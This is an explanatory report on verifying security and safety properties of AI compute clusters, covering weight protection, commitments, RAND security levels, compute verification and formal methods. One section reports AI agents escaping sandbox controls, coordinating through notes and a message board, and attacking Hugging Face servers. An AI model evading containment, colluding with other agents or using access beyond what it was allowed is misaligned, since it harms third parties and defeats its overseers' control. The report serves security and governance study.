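# Verified safety properties for AI compute clusters: methods, funding and governance

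## What is an AI compute cluster, and who wants proof of how it behaves?

An AI compute cluster is a set of servers with AI chips, linked by fast networks and run as one machine, together with the building, power supply, staff and management software that keep it going. Companies use clusters to train AI models and to answer requests with them. A cluster has a verified safety property when someone other than its operator can check a stated claim about it, such as that nobody can copy a model out of the building, or that only declared computing jobs ran. How much outsiders can check without trusting the operator depends on what the cluster consists of and where the valuable things in it move.

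### From chip to building

The basic part of a cluster is the accelerator, a chip built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding models from thieves, puts Nvidia's share of the market at about 92%. Very fast memory beside each accelerator holds the model while it runs. An ordinary processor, called the host, sends data to the accelerator and starts its jobs. A few accelerators with their hosts and network cards make up a server, and servers are stacked in racks.

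*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators in five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. Each pair of racks holds 72 accelerators connected by their own short-range network. A "back-end" network joins the racks at 800 gigabits per second for each accelerator, and a separate "front-end" Ethernet network adds 200 gigabits per second for general traffic. The site also has storage systems, ordinary servers that prepare data, and cooling equipment for chips that draw up to 1.2 kilowatts each. Meta plans the site as one part of a one-gigawatt build-out.

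One can also divide the machine by function, as in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The computing zone contains the accelerators, and the storage zone holds the data. The access zone connects the machine to the outside world through a gateway for users' requests and special servers for moving bulk data in and out. Administrators use the management zone to schedule jobs, grant permissions and watch for faults.

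The management zone usually gets less attention than it should. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine, replace its firmware (the built-in software that starts it) and change how it boots. The controller works independently of the server's operating system and has its own network, so an inspector who watched only the front-end and back-end networks would miss a way out of the cluster.

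Insiders and suppliers also pose risks. Employees and contractors can abuse their access, and Guo and Tomlinson now count autonomous AI agents as insiders. Parts come from factories around the world, and much of the software is written by people the cluster's operator doesn't know. In December 2022 an attacker inserted a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models.

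### Where weights, user data and outputs travel

Model weights are the trained numbers in a model. A toy model might predict a house price as 3,000 times the floor area minus 500 times the age of the house. Its weights are 3,000 and −500, and whoever copies those two numbers has the whole model. Large models have far more weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the weights of leading models as terabyte-scale files that represent investments of hundreds of millions of dollars.

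Training produces these numbers. Staff bring in text, images and code from outside, and ordinary servers cut the material into tokens (word fragments that the model handles as numbers) and store them. The weights start out as random values. The training job spreads the model and data across thousands of accelerators, then repeats one step many times. In each step, every accelerator runs its share of the data through the model, measures the error in the predictions, and calculates which way each weight should move to reduce it. The accelerators pool these corrections, called gradients, over the back-end network and adjust the weights. Because hardware in such a cluster fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, the job repeatedly saves checkpoints, which are copies of its state including the current weights, to storage. The last checkpoint is the finished model, but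 earlier ones may also be worth stealing.

Using the finished model is called inference. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract. The request reaches the gateway, which checks the user's credentials, may filter the text and often logs it. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a paper on planning such services, describes the next steps. Admission software accepts the request, and a router sends it to one of many copies of the model. There the accelerators process the whole contract at once ("prefill"), then produce the answer one token at a time ("decode"), caching intermediate results to avoid repeating work for each new token. If a copy of the model is too large for one machine, the request also uses parts of the model stored on other machines, as *Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads in Large-Scale Language Model Serving* (2026) explains. The answer goes back through the gateway,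 where the operator may log it too.

The contract has now left traces in the log, in the cache and perhaps in the memory of several machines. How long they last depends on the system. *Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads* describes a cache that the system releases when the request finishes, while *Simple is Better* (2026), another paper on scheduling requests, describes one that stays in memory so that later requests can reuse it. Guo and Tomlinson note that an accelerator can expose leftover data to the next customer if its memory isn't properly cleared. A promise to delete a conversation has to cover all of these places.

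Much security design relies on the fact that a model's weights are far larger than its outputs. A long answer takes up a few kilobytes. A terabyte of weights would take 40 seconds to cross a 200-gigabit-per-second link, but about 93 days if the link were limited to one megabit per second. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires every system that touches the weights to be in an enclave with a limit on outbound traffic, and larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. SL5 is the highest level on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, and is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

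Such a limit helps only if the weights are stored nowhere else. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on SL5, said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. It also does not stop distillation, an attack in which an outsider sends a model many questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Proof that the weights cannot leave is therefore not proof that nobody can copy what the model does.

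### Fingerprints, signatures and what one has to trust

Most proposals for checking a cluster from outside use a few standard tools from cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 256-bit number that begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so people can check whether two files are identical by comparing their fingerprints.

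This lets an operator make a commitment. For example, on 1 March it gives an inspector the hash of a training log. If the inspector asks for the log in June, the operator cannot substitute an altered version, because the hash would no longer match. Until then, the inspector learns almost nothing from the hash, unless the data has so few possible values, such as yes or no, that the inspector can hash each one and see which matches. To prevent this, the operator hashes the message *m* together with a long random number *r*, gives the inspector *c* = H(*r*, *m*), and reveals *m* and *r* when the inspector asks for the log.

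Commitments also work for a file too big or too secret to show in full. The operator splits a terabyte of weights into about a million one-megabyte blocks, hashes each block, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It hands over only that final hash. To show later that a particular block belonged to the file, it needs to reveal the block and 20 hashes (2²⁰ is a little over a million), which total 640 bytes.

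A commitment cannot make a statement true. The log may have been false on 1 March, and the hash of a set of weights is no evidence that the accelerators were running those weights.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. An engineer who releases a new driver signs the file with a private key that nobody else has. Every server holds the matching public key and uses it to check the signature, and the check fails if even one byte of the file has changed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires all code to pass testing and be signed before it runs in a weight enclave. The signature shows who approved the code, so it is only as reliable as that person's judgement and their care of the key.

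Suppose someone claims that a server ran only one particular program last night and offers the server's log as evidence. The operating system wrote the log, the firmware loaded the operating system, and the baseboard controller can replace the firmware. If any of these is corrupt, the log may be false. These components and the underlying chip form the claim's trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

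The base varies with the claim. For example, the claim that data left the building at no more than one megabit per second depends on a limiter on the cable and on there being no other way out, but hardly at all on the server's operating system. Designers try to keep the base small. Guo and Tomlinson recommend starting from a hardware root of trust, an unalterable component that checks each piece of software before it runs, though that component must itself be trusted.

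### Who wants assurance, and about what

A hospital that sends patient notes to a model on somebody else's cluster wants to know that nobody there can read them. The model's developer, which often rents the cluster too, wants to know that its weights are safe from theft. *CloakLM* argues that inference exposes weights more than training does, because companies run it on rented accelerators in shared data centres in many places, and the same weights stay there through millions of requests. Theft costs the developer its investment, but Thiergart is more concerned that the thief can then strip out the safety training and use the model for anything. IAPS expects private firms to spend too little on security because much of that harm falls on other people.

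Governments worry about diversion, the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country that the exporting state has barred. They also worry that properly sold chips will be used for something dangerous, such as helping to build weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which restricts harmless uses as well as military ones. It argues that a government might not need such broad bans if it could check how exported chips were being used. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) also suggests a domestic use, in which developers would continuously prove to a regulator that they meet security requirements.

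Rival states have the demand that is hardest to meet. Baker and colleagues start from the premise that a state that limits its own AI development loses ground if its rival cheats, so neither will agree to limits without a way to check. Each would want proof that a data centre is not being used for a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the site register what its chips did and that outsiders check the register. The hours left unexplained would have to be too few for a violation. The paper calls the task difficult, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a violation would need.

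These wishes conflict. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" between users who want privacy, model owners who want their weights safe, and operators who must protect the facility from malicious code that a tenant might bring. The same draft recommends logging users' requests and the model's answers to catch distillation, which the hospital would rather avoid. The conflict is sharper with a foreign inspector, because the code, data and weights that would settle the question are what the developer least wants to show. Much of the research is therefore about ways to check a claim without seeing the information behind it.

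The public's interest is newer and concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on computers by themselves. Developers test agents' abilities inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and everyone outside the sandbox relies on that isolation.

In July 2026 the isolation failed at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills under reduced safeguards when agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. From 10 July they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining limited private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that took part in the unsanctioned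 activity between 7 and 13 July. Of these, 700 worked together on the attack, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports about 70,000 messages and files exchanged on the agents' improvised message board. Greenblatt and Cotra belonged to a team from the research groups METR and Redwood Research that spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm.

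The property that failed, "these agents cannot reach the internet or one another", was an assumption about how OpenAI had configured its systems. According to OpenAI's timeline, it first failed on 12 May, nearly ten weeks before the alarm, when an agent left a note for other agents. The first unintended internet access followed on 26 May. An internal team saw instances of both in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn of their significance. The outside investigators came in afterwards.

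Stronger separation is possible. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own platform, describes a test cluster with no route to the internet or to internal systems, kept physically separate because the developer did not want to rely on policy alone. OpenAI has since moved in the same direction. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026) reports that after another escape in September, the company suspended its most advanced training until 1 October. About three weeks later, it said developers should train leading models without internet access, using a stored copy of web content instead. Anthropic, a competitor, doubts that a stored copy can replace the web for complex research tasks. To confirm that a training run was offline, an outsider would have to account for every network route out of the building, including the management network.

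## What does it mean for a cluster's safety property to be verified?

"This training run was offline" could mean that no accelerator had a route to the internet, that the management network had no route either, or only that the agents in the run had no browser. An inspector would check different things for each. Calling a cluster's property verified requires stating five things: the exact claim, the threat model (who might cheat or attack, with what access and resources), the evidence, who can check it, and how much confidence the check provides. The party making the claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier.

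*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification more loosely, as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. That includes studying satellite photographs without the other side's help. Photographs can show a data centre being built but not what its accelerators are computing, and Harack and colleagues expect little from such one-sided methods for rules about computation.

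### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The claim "our cluster is secure" is too vague for any observation to contradict. Aarne makes the same point about policy, arguing that governments need a precise standard for a property before they can mandate it or make agreements about it. The claim also needs dates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, warns that a conclusion can be accurate on the day of the assessment and misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. It recommends that every finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops holding.

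Without a threat model, people apply a correct result to adversaries it doesn't cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That figure comes from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises training as something else, which is the case a treaty inspector cares about. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of overseeing models in use, and describes each adversary by skill and by role (the developer, the company that runs the model, the user, or someone who retrains it). Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

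A safety claim without evidence is unverified, even if it is precise. For example, the isolation of OpenAI's agents was defined precisely enough to verify, but it was only assumed to hold until it failed in 2026.

Evidence is of little use if only the prover can examine it, as when an operator keeps a perfect log on its own disk. Opening the log to a rival state would reveal secrets, and Harack and colleagues regard this "transparency-security tradeoff" as the central political obstacle to some agreements. The doubters must also trust whoever checks the evidence. If two states suspect each other, a certificate from a chip company in one of them will do little to reassure the other.

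Confidence is the part that people most often drop, and there is some simple mathematics behind it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that fingerprint all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier later picks fingerprints at random and demands the data behind them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, then *k* random challenges catch at least one false record with probability

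1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was, but only about a 27% chance if the operator falsified one in ten thousand. The number of records sampled is therefore meaningful only alongside the smallest fraction of falsified records that the verifier needs to detect.

A 96% chance of catching a cheat differs from 96% confidence that the operator is honest, because that confidence also depends on how likely the verifier thought cheating was beforehand. A clean result lowers a 50% prior probability of cheating on that scale to about 4%, and an 80% prior to about 14%. Baker and colleagues mention 90% credence in compliance as a level that a verifier might accept, and two states with different suspicions would need different amounts of checking to reach it.

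How much protection is enough depends on what happens after a failure. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That standard suits a treaty, because a state that expects to be caught has a reason not to cheat. It is a poor standard for protecting model weights, because detecting the tampering doesn't undo the theft.

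### What a cluster could claim

Keeping a model's weights confidential prevents anyone from copying the model, but it doesn't protect the ideas behind it, since someone can reveal a training insight in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets up a separate five-level scale for these ideas.

Integrity means that the software and weights in use are the approved ones. A saboteur who cannot steal a terabyte of data may still be able to change a few files so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain phrase. A limit on outbound traffic does not prevent this, because the attack does not require moving any data out of the cluster.

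Containment keeps programs in the cluster from affecting anything outside it except through agreed channels. It would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, but it would not stop a model from giving a dangerous answer through the gateway, which is an agreed channel.

A claim about workload identity states which jobs ran, with which model and data. It rules out a training run that the operator has recorded as customer service. A claim about the amount of compute gives the number of arithmetic operations in a job or a period, though even an exact count would not show what the operations were for. It rules out secretly passing a legal threshold. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already counts its operations, but Ansari rates these counters as weak evidence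 against a hostile operator because firmware can access them and engineers built them for debugging.

Verifying location means confirming that the chips are where a registry lists them, which rules out diversion to a barred buyer. Inspectors can visit and look for a random sample of the registered chips, or the chips can answer timed signals from servers around the world. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the weak point of the remote method is the secret key inside each chip, because anyone who extracts it can make another device answer in the chip's place.

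The last candidate is the presence of required safeguards. Aarne gives the example of proving that a particular model is in use with particular protections against misuse. Such a proof rules out the possibility that the operator turned the safeguards off after inspectors left. Establishing whether the safeguards work requires testing the model. The proof also depends on integrity, because an operator who can swap software unnoticed can also remove the safeguards.

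### Proved, attested, attacked or audited

Evidence for any of these properties comes in four grades. We can illustrate the difference with a small component, the device that limits traffic on the outgoing cable to one megabit per second.

An engineer can write the limit as a mathematical statement and use software to check a proof that the circuit design obeys it for every possible input. This is formal verification, and it makes the claim *proved*. The proof covers only the design, so it doesn't show that the factory built that design or that the cluster has no second cable.

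The claim is *attested* if the limiter's own chip signs a statement identifying the device and the software it has loaded. The signature ties the claim to a specific physical device, as long as nobody has extracted the signing key, but it doesn't show that the software is free of mistakes.

*Tested by attack* means that a red team, people whose job is to break the guarantee, tried to get data past the limiter. If they fail, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill, time and access. For example, failure by a team that had only a weekend, the manual and no access to the server room is weak evidence that the limiter would stop a foreign intelligence service.

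A claim is *audited on paper* when a reviewer has read the network plan, the purchase records and the reports of earlier checks, and perhaps interviewed staff. A dishonest operator can fool this reviewer fairly easily. But the reviewer can ask who holds the keys and whether engineers skip the approval step when they are busy, which a proof about a circuit cannot show. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security rules, and identified compliance checking as one of four foundations, along with capable institutions, clear requirements and enforcement.

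Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits in a related way, with four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest level could rule out deception on any scale that matters. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and the top two are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

The four grades of evidence are not a ranking, since a proof about one chip can be worth less than a good team's month-long attack on the whole building. Most claims about a cluster mix the grades, and each claim is only as strong as its worst-supported step. For example, the claim that data leaves at no more than one megabit per second might rest on a proof that the limiter works and on an inspector's word that there is no second cable. An attacker would then ignore the limiter and try to get a second cable in place or compromise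 the inspector.

### Security levels and the attackers behind them

The best-known scale in the field, from RAND (2024), sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on a low-priority target |
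| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Criminal hacker groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations (OC4) | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations (OC5) | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

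The last two rows differ in the attacker's effort. According to RAND, the leading states can mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, while an SL5 operation has a dedicated team that tailors its research to one target.

To decide what each level requires, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They estimated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence against a method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it, and each level includes the defences of the levels below. The researchers also adjusted the lists of defences on the experts' advice. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

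Each score applies to a single operation. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. A level that "likely" stops one attempt may therefore not stop a campaign of repeated attempts.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 yet, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. In a 2025 talk Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few parts of SL4 in place. The companies don't publish their security levels, so this is one informed person's estimate. RAND's experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

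An SL number supplies two of the five parts of a verified property, the claim and the threat model. RAND states that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the later SL5 standard is an attempt to turn the top level into requirements. A company that announces "we are at SL3" has said which attackers it claims to withstand, but an outsider still needs evidence and someone to check it. The scale also covers only theft or imitation of the weights, not sabotage of the model or misuse through the normal gateway. And because it treats the operator as the defender, it can't settle cases where the operator is suspected of cheating.

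### "This cluster ran only inference during the reporting period"

A state under an agreement not to train large models might make that claim. Suppose the cluster's operator declares 10,000 accelerators and reports how they were used over 30 days, a total of 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The report lists inference jobs for 90% of those hours and idle time for the rest.

"Inference" must be defined first. If it means running a model without changing its weights, the claim would be true even if the cluster spent the month producing millions of answers for another cluster to train on. An agreement meant to prevent this has to rule it out explicitly.

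The claim then splits into three parts, along lines that Baker and colleagues drew for international rules in general.

Correctness means that each declared job was what the operator said it was. A job labelled "customer requests, model M" could really have been training a new model, even if the hours add up and every accelerator is on the list. The verifier can test correctness by replay. The operator hands over hash commitments to the weights, requests and answers, and a machine that both sides trust reruns a random sample of the requests. The replay should also measure how long the work takes, because an operator who served the requests in half the declared hours could have used the other half for training.

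Completeness means that the cluster ran no jobs other than the declared ones. Here every declared job passes the replay, but undeclared jobs ran during the 720,000 GPU-hours reported as idle. At 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible working rate for an H100, those hours yield about 10²⁴ operations, so ten such months would reach the EU threshold.

Coverage requires that every chip be declared. An operator could truthfully report every job on its 10,000 declared accelerators and keep 2,000 more in an undeclared hall. Over 30 days, those 2,000 would yield twice as much computation as the hidden idle time. Verifying a property of "this cluster" strictly requires searching only its site, but if the agreement covers everything a country does, the verifier has to look for whole data centres elsewhere.

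A report can pass all three tests and still show that the claim is false. For example, the operator may openly declare a forbidden training job and hope that nobody notices. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because the verifier solves it by comparing the declarations with the rules, not by testing whether the declarations are true.

The fingerprinting devices of Cankaya and colleagues provide evidence about correctness and completeness, but they don't cover undeclared chips. The evidence also depends on someone physically monitoring the site, since data could otherwise leave by radio or an unlisted cable. Even with that monitoring, devices at the outer boundary don't directly prevent a hidden training run, but are meant to keep its results from leaving through the monitored cables. The evidence therefore supports the claim that no results of undeclared jobs left by these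 cables, which is weaker than the claim that only inference ran.

Overall confidence is about as high as confidence in the weakest of the three parts, not the average of all three. If the verifier would catch a false declaration with 95% probability, hidden jobs with 90% and hidden chips with 30%, a sensible cheater would hide chips, and the whole scheme would catch them with about 30% probability. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could also split a violation, putting 60% of the forbidden amount into idle hours and another 60% onto hidden chips, which stays under the limit in each place but exceeds it in total. They propose setting the limit for each part at, say, half the overall limit.

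The word "only" makes the claim hard to verify. To show that a cluster served model M for a million hours, the operator needs to establish correctness but doesn't need to account for idle hours or hidden chips. To show that something did not happen, the operator must account for everything the cluster did. This helps to explain why Harack and colleagues judged that rules about data-centre computation were not verifiable when they wrote, but would be after five years of serious effort.

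### A secure cluster can run a harmful model

A cluster can meet SL5, have every job on the register and let no agent get out, and the model it serves may still tell a patient to take ten times the right dose. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk from leading AI systems: information security, deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as harmful errors or the pursuit of a wrong goal, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Securing the cluster does little about the last three, and it protects a dangerous model just as well as a harmless one.

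These properties of infrastructure count as safety properties partly because other safety work depends on them. A laboratory may spend months testing a model for dangerous abilities, but without verified integrity the public can't know that the tested model is the one in service. Safety training offers little protection once someone steals the weights, because the thief can remove it. Containment affects safety more directly, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Enforcing rules on dangerous training also requires some way to find out what large clusters are doing.

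The first objection to the word "verified" is that people may misunderstand it. A hospital manager who reads "verified safety property" on a supplier's website may think it means that the model is safe for patients. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a related mistake, in which someone examines one part of a system and treats the result as a judgement of the whole.

A deeper objection is that several of these properties are only proxies for the harm people fear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses "no large training run" as a goal because large runs are a rough proxy for danger and easier to discuss than danger itself. That proxy is weakening because, as Ansari describes, a model can gain ability after training by making many attempts at a problem, reasoning for longer, or working with tools and a memory. As an illustration,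 an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts. On those figures, the idle hours in the example above would be enough to train the second model, and a cluster that ran only inference could be doing the most dangerous computing in the country. Baker and colleagues accept that, even when compliance is certain, a separate analysis is needed to determine whether a technical rule serves its purpose.

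The objection applies more strongly to some properties than to others. Containment and the presence of safeguards each block a way a model could do damage, so the name "safety property" fits them reasonably well. A cluster's location and amount of compute don't prevent harm by themselves. They matter for safety only if the rule that uses them is a good one, and an inspector can count every chip correctly without testing whether it is.

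## Which parts of a cluster can be proved correct?

Engineers can use formal verification to prove that some small parts of a cluster work as specified, including message filters, encryption code and the core of an operating system. These parts control much of what crosses the cluster's internal boundaries. Verifying the accelerator drivers would take much more work, and nobody knows how to prove that a large model behaves well. Formal verification is easiest to follow on a component with only four rules.

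### A gate with four rules

Suppose a gate sits on the cable between the machines that hold a model's weights and the rest of the building. It should forward a message only if the first byte is 1, the second byte is a number n no greater than 100, and exactly n bytes of text follow.

An engineer starts by turning this into a formula, the specification. For a message *m* of |*m*| bytes, whose first two bytes are *m*₀ and *m*₁:

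OK(*m*) ⟺ |*m*| ≥ 2 and *m*₀ = 1 and *m*₁ ≤ 100 and |*m*| = *m*₁ + 2.

For every *m*, the gate must forward *m* if OK(*m*) is true and forward nothing otherwise. The program makes the four checks in that order and drops the message at the first failure. The engineer also needs a model, a mathematical description of what each instruction in the program does.

The proof is short. If the program forwards *m*, then *m* has passed all four checks, so OK(*m*) is true. If OK(*m*) is true, no check fails and the program forwards *m*. The engineer must also show that the program never reads a byte that isn't there. This holds because the program checks the message's length before it reads *m*₀ or *m*₁. If it read those bytes first, the proof would fail on a one-byte message. A missing length check of this kind caused Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read secret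 keys out of other people's computers without leaving a trace (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

There are more than 10²⁴⁵ possible messages of up to 102 bytes, which is too many to test. The proof covers all of them as well as the longer ones.

Proofs about real systems are too long for people to check reliably by eye, so engineers write them in the language of a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean. A small program inside the assistant checks every step against the rules of logic. Readers then have to trust the checker and the proof's assumptions, but not its author.

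A correct proof can mislead if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the model treats a message's length as an ordinary whole number, but the gate's chip stores it in one byte, which holds values only up to 255. The chip would record a 358-byte message as 102 bytes long (358 − 256). If the message's first two bytes were 1 and 100, the gate would forward all 358 bytes even though the proof is correct.

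A perfect gate also enforces only its specification, and this one allows 100 bytes of arbitrary data in each message. At ten messages a second, a thief would need about 32 years to get a terabyte of weights through, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single message.

### seL4 and HACMS

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the hardware, so a mistake there can undo every other protection. In 2009 an Australian team published a proof for seL4, a microkernel that does little more than share out memory and processor time and pass messages between programs. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor). The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long. Design, documentation, code and proof together took about 25 person-years,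 with about 20 spent on the proof, including nine on tools and libraries that later projects could use.

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail and proved that each lower level does only what the level above it allows. At the top level, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. At the middle level, it chooses by priority, and the C code implements that choice with real data structures. Before the team began verifying the C code, student projects and a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in it. The proof exposed another 144, many of them simple typos.

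One later feature changed less than 5% of the code, but proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended the proof to the binary code that the processor executes, which removed the need to trust the compiler (the program that translates C into binary). They report that the proof had by then stayed current through almost a decade of changes. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) still listed three gaps: the start-up code was unverified, the model of the memory hardware was abstract, and the proof did not rule out leaks through timing.

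HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether such methods could keep attackers out of whole vehicles. The attackers knew everything about the design and had all the source code, but they had no physical access to the vehicle, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct. The programme first gave a professional red team six weeks to attack the original vehicles. Among other things, the team took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

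The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software as about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. They proved that it was memory-safe, meaning that no input could make it read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. They also proved that it would drop any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, which is our gate with an identity check added. After 16 months the red team got another six weeks and failed to break in. The rebuild left only about 80% of the quadcopter's satellite navigation working.

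A different HACMS design is more relevant to clusters. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, describes how seL4 divided one computer into two partitions, one containing the security-critical code and the other running ordinary, unproved Linux with the camera software. The red team started with its own code inside the Linux partition. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, says that the verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a pilot. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes that helicopter flying a course by itself in February 2017, while the safety pilot did not touch the controls.

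In HACMS, Fisher and colleagues proved a handful of properties of one quadcopter, and a good team failed to break it by radio in six weeks. This is strong evidence that the quadcopter resists that kind of attack, but its 80,000 lines of code did not get the full proof of correctness that seL4 did. The published evidence therefore supports less than Dalrymple (2025) claims in *flexHEG*, which takes HACMS as proof that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs and concludes that in software "the defender just wins".

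Since then, proved code has gone into everyday use, mostly in cryptography, where programs are short and public standards define exactly what they should compute. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* lists Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal among the products that use his team's verified code. Amazon Web Services (2026) describes formal verification in a library that performs trillions of cryptographic operations a day. Apple's recent proofs for its own library took more than 50,000 steps, according to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next-gen attacks on encryption*. Adoption has been slower in other software. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a May 2026 presentation by a senior US defence official, was still setting out a strategy to move these methods from research into use.

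### A data centre built around its boundaries

In HACMS, the camera's Linux system could stay unproved because its isolation from the rest of the system was proved. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole building. It proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility that runs finished models. The design strictly divides the system into "realms", connects them through one-way links, and uses formally verified protocols for whatever passes between them. Engineers would include only the features the facility needs, and would use formal methods on the critical components from the first concept down to the circuits.

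The one-way links are data diodes. A common type is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software fault or stolen password can make it send anything back. The sender therefore gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so ordinary internet protocols, which depend on acknowledgements, don't work. Designers compensate by sending each packet several times. If the link loses one packet in a thousand at random, sending each packet three times reduces the loss to one in a billion.

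The case for a diode is most convincing when no data has to leave the system. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) gives a formal argument for the security of a terminal that receives data one way and runs its model locally. The user reads the answer at the terminal, which has no return path to any network. Srinivasan and Vasu have filed for a patent on parts of their design. A data centre with distant users, by contrast, has to send answers out. A second diode, pointing outwards, would stop attackers from coming in by that route but would not limit what leaves. Something like our gate has to impose that limit, so the gate is where proof matters most.

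*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides for a March conference, shows how a designer might arrive at such a building. Comer, of RAND, and Young, a consultant, began with the losses that a data centre must avoid. They listed the steps that a generic data centre carries out, removed every step and feature it could do without, specified how the remaining controllers must behave, and repeated the process. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

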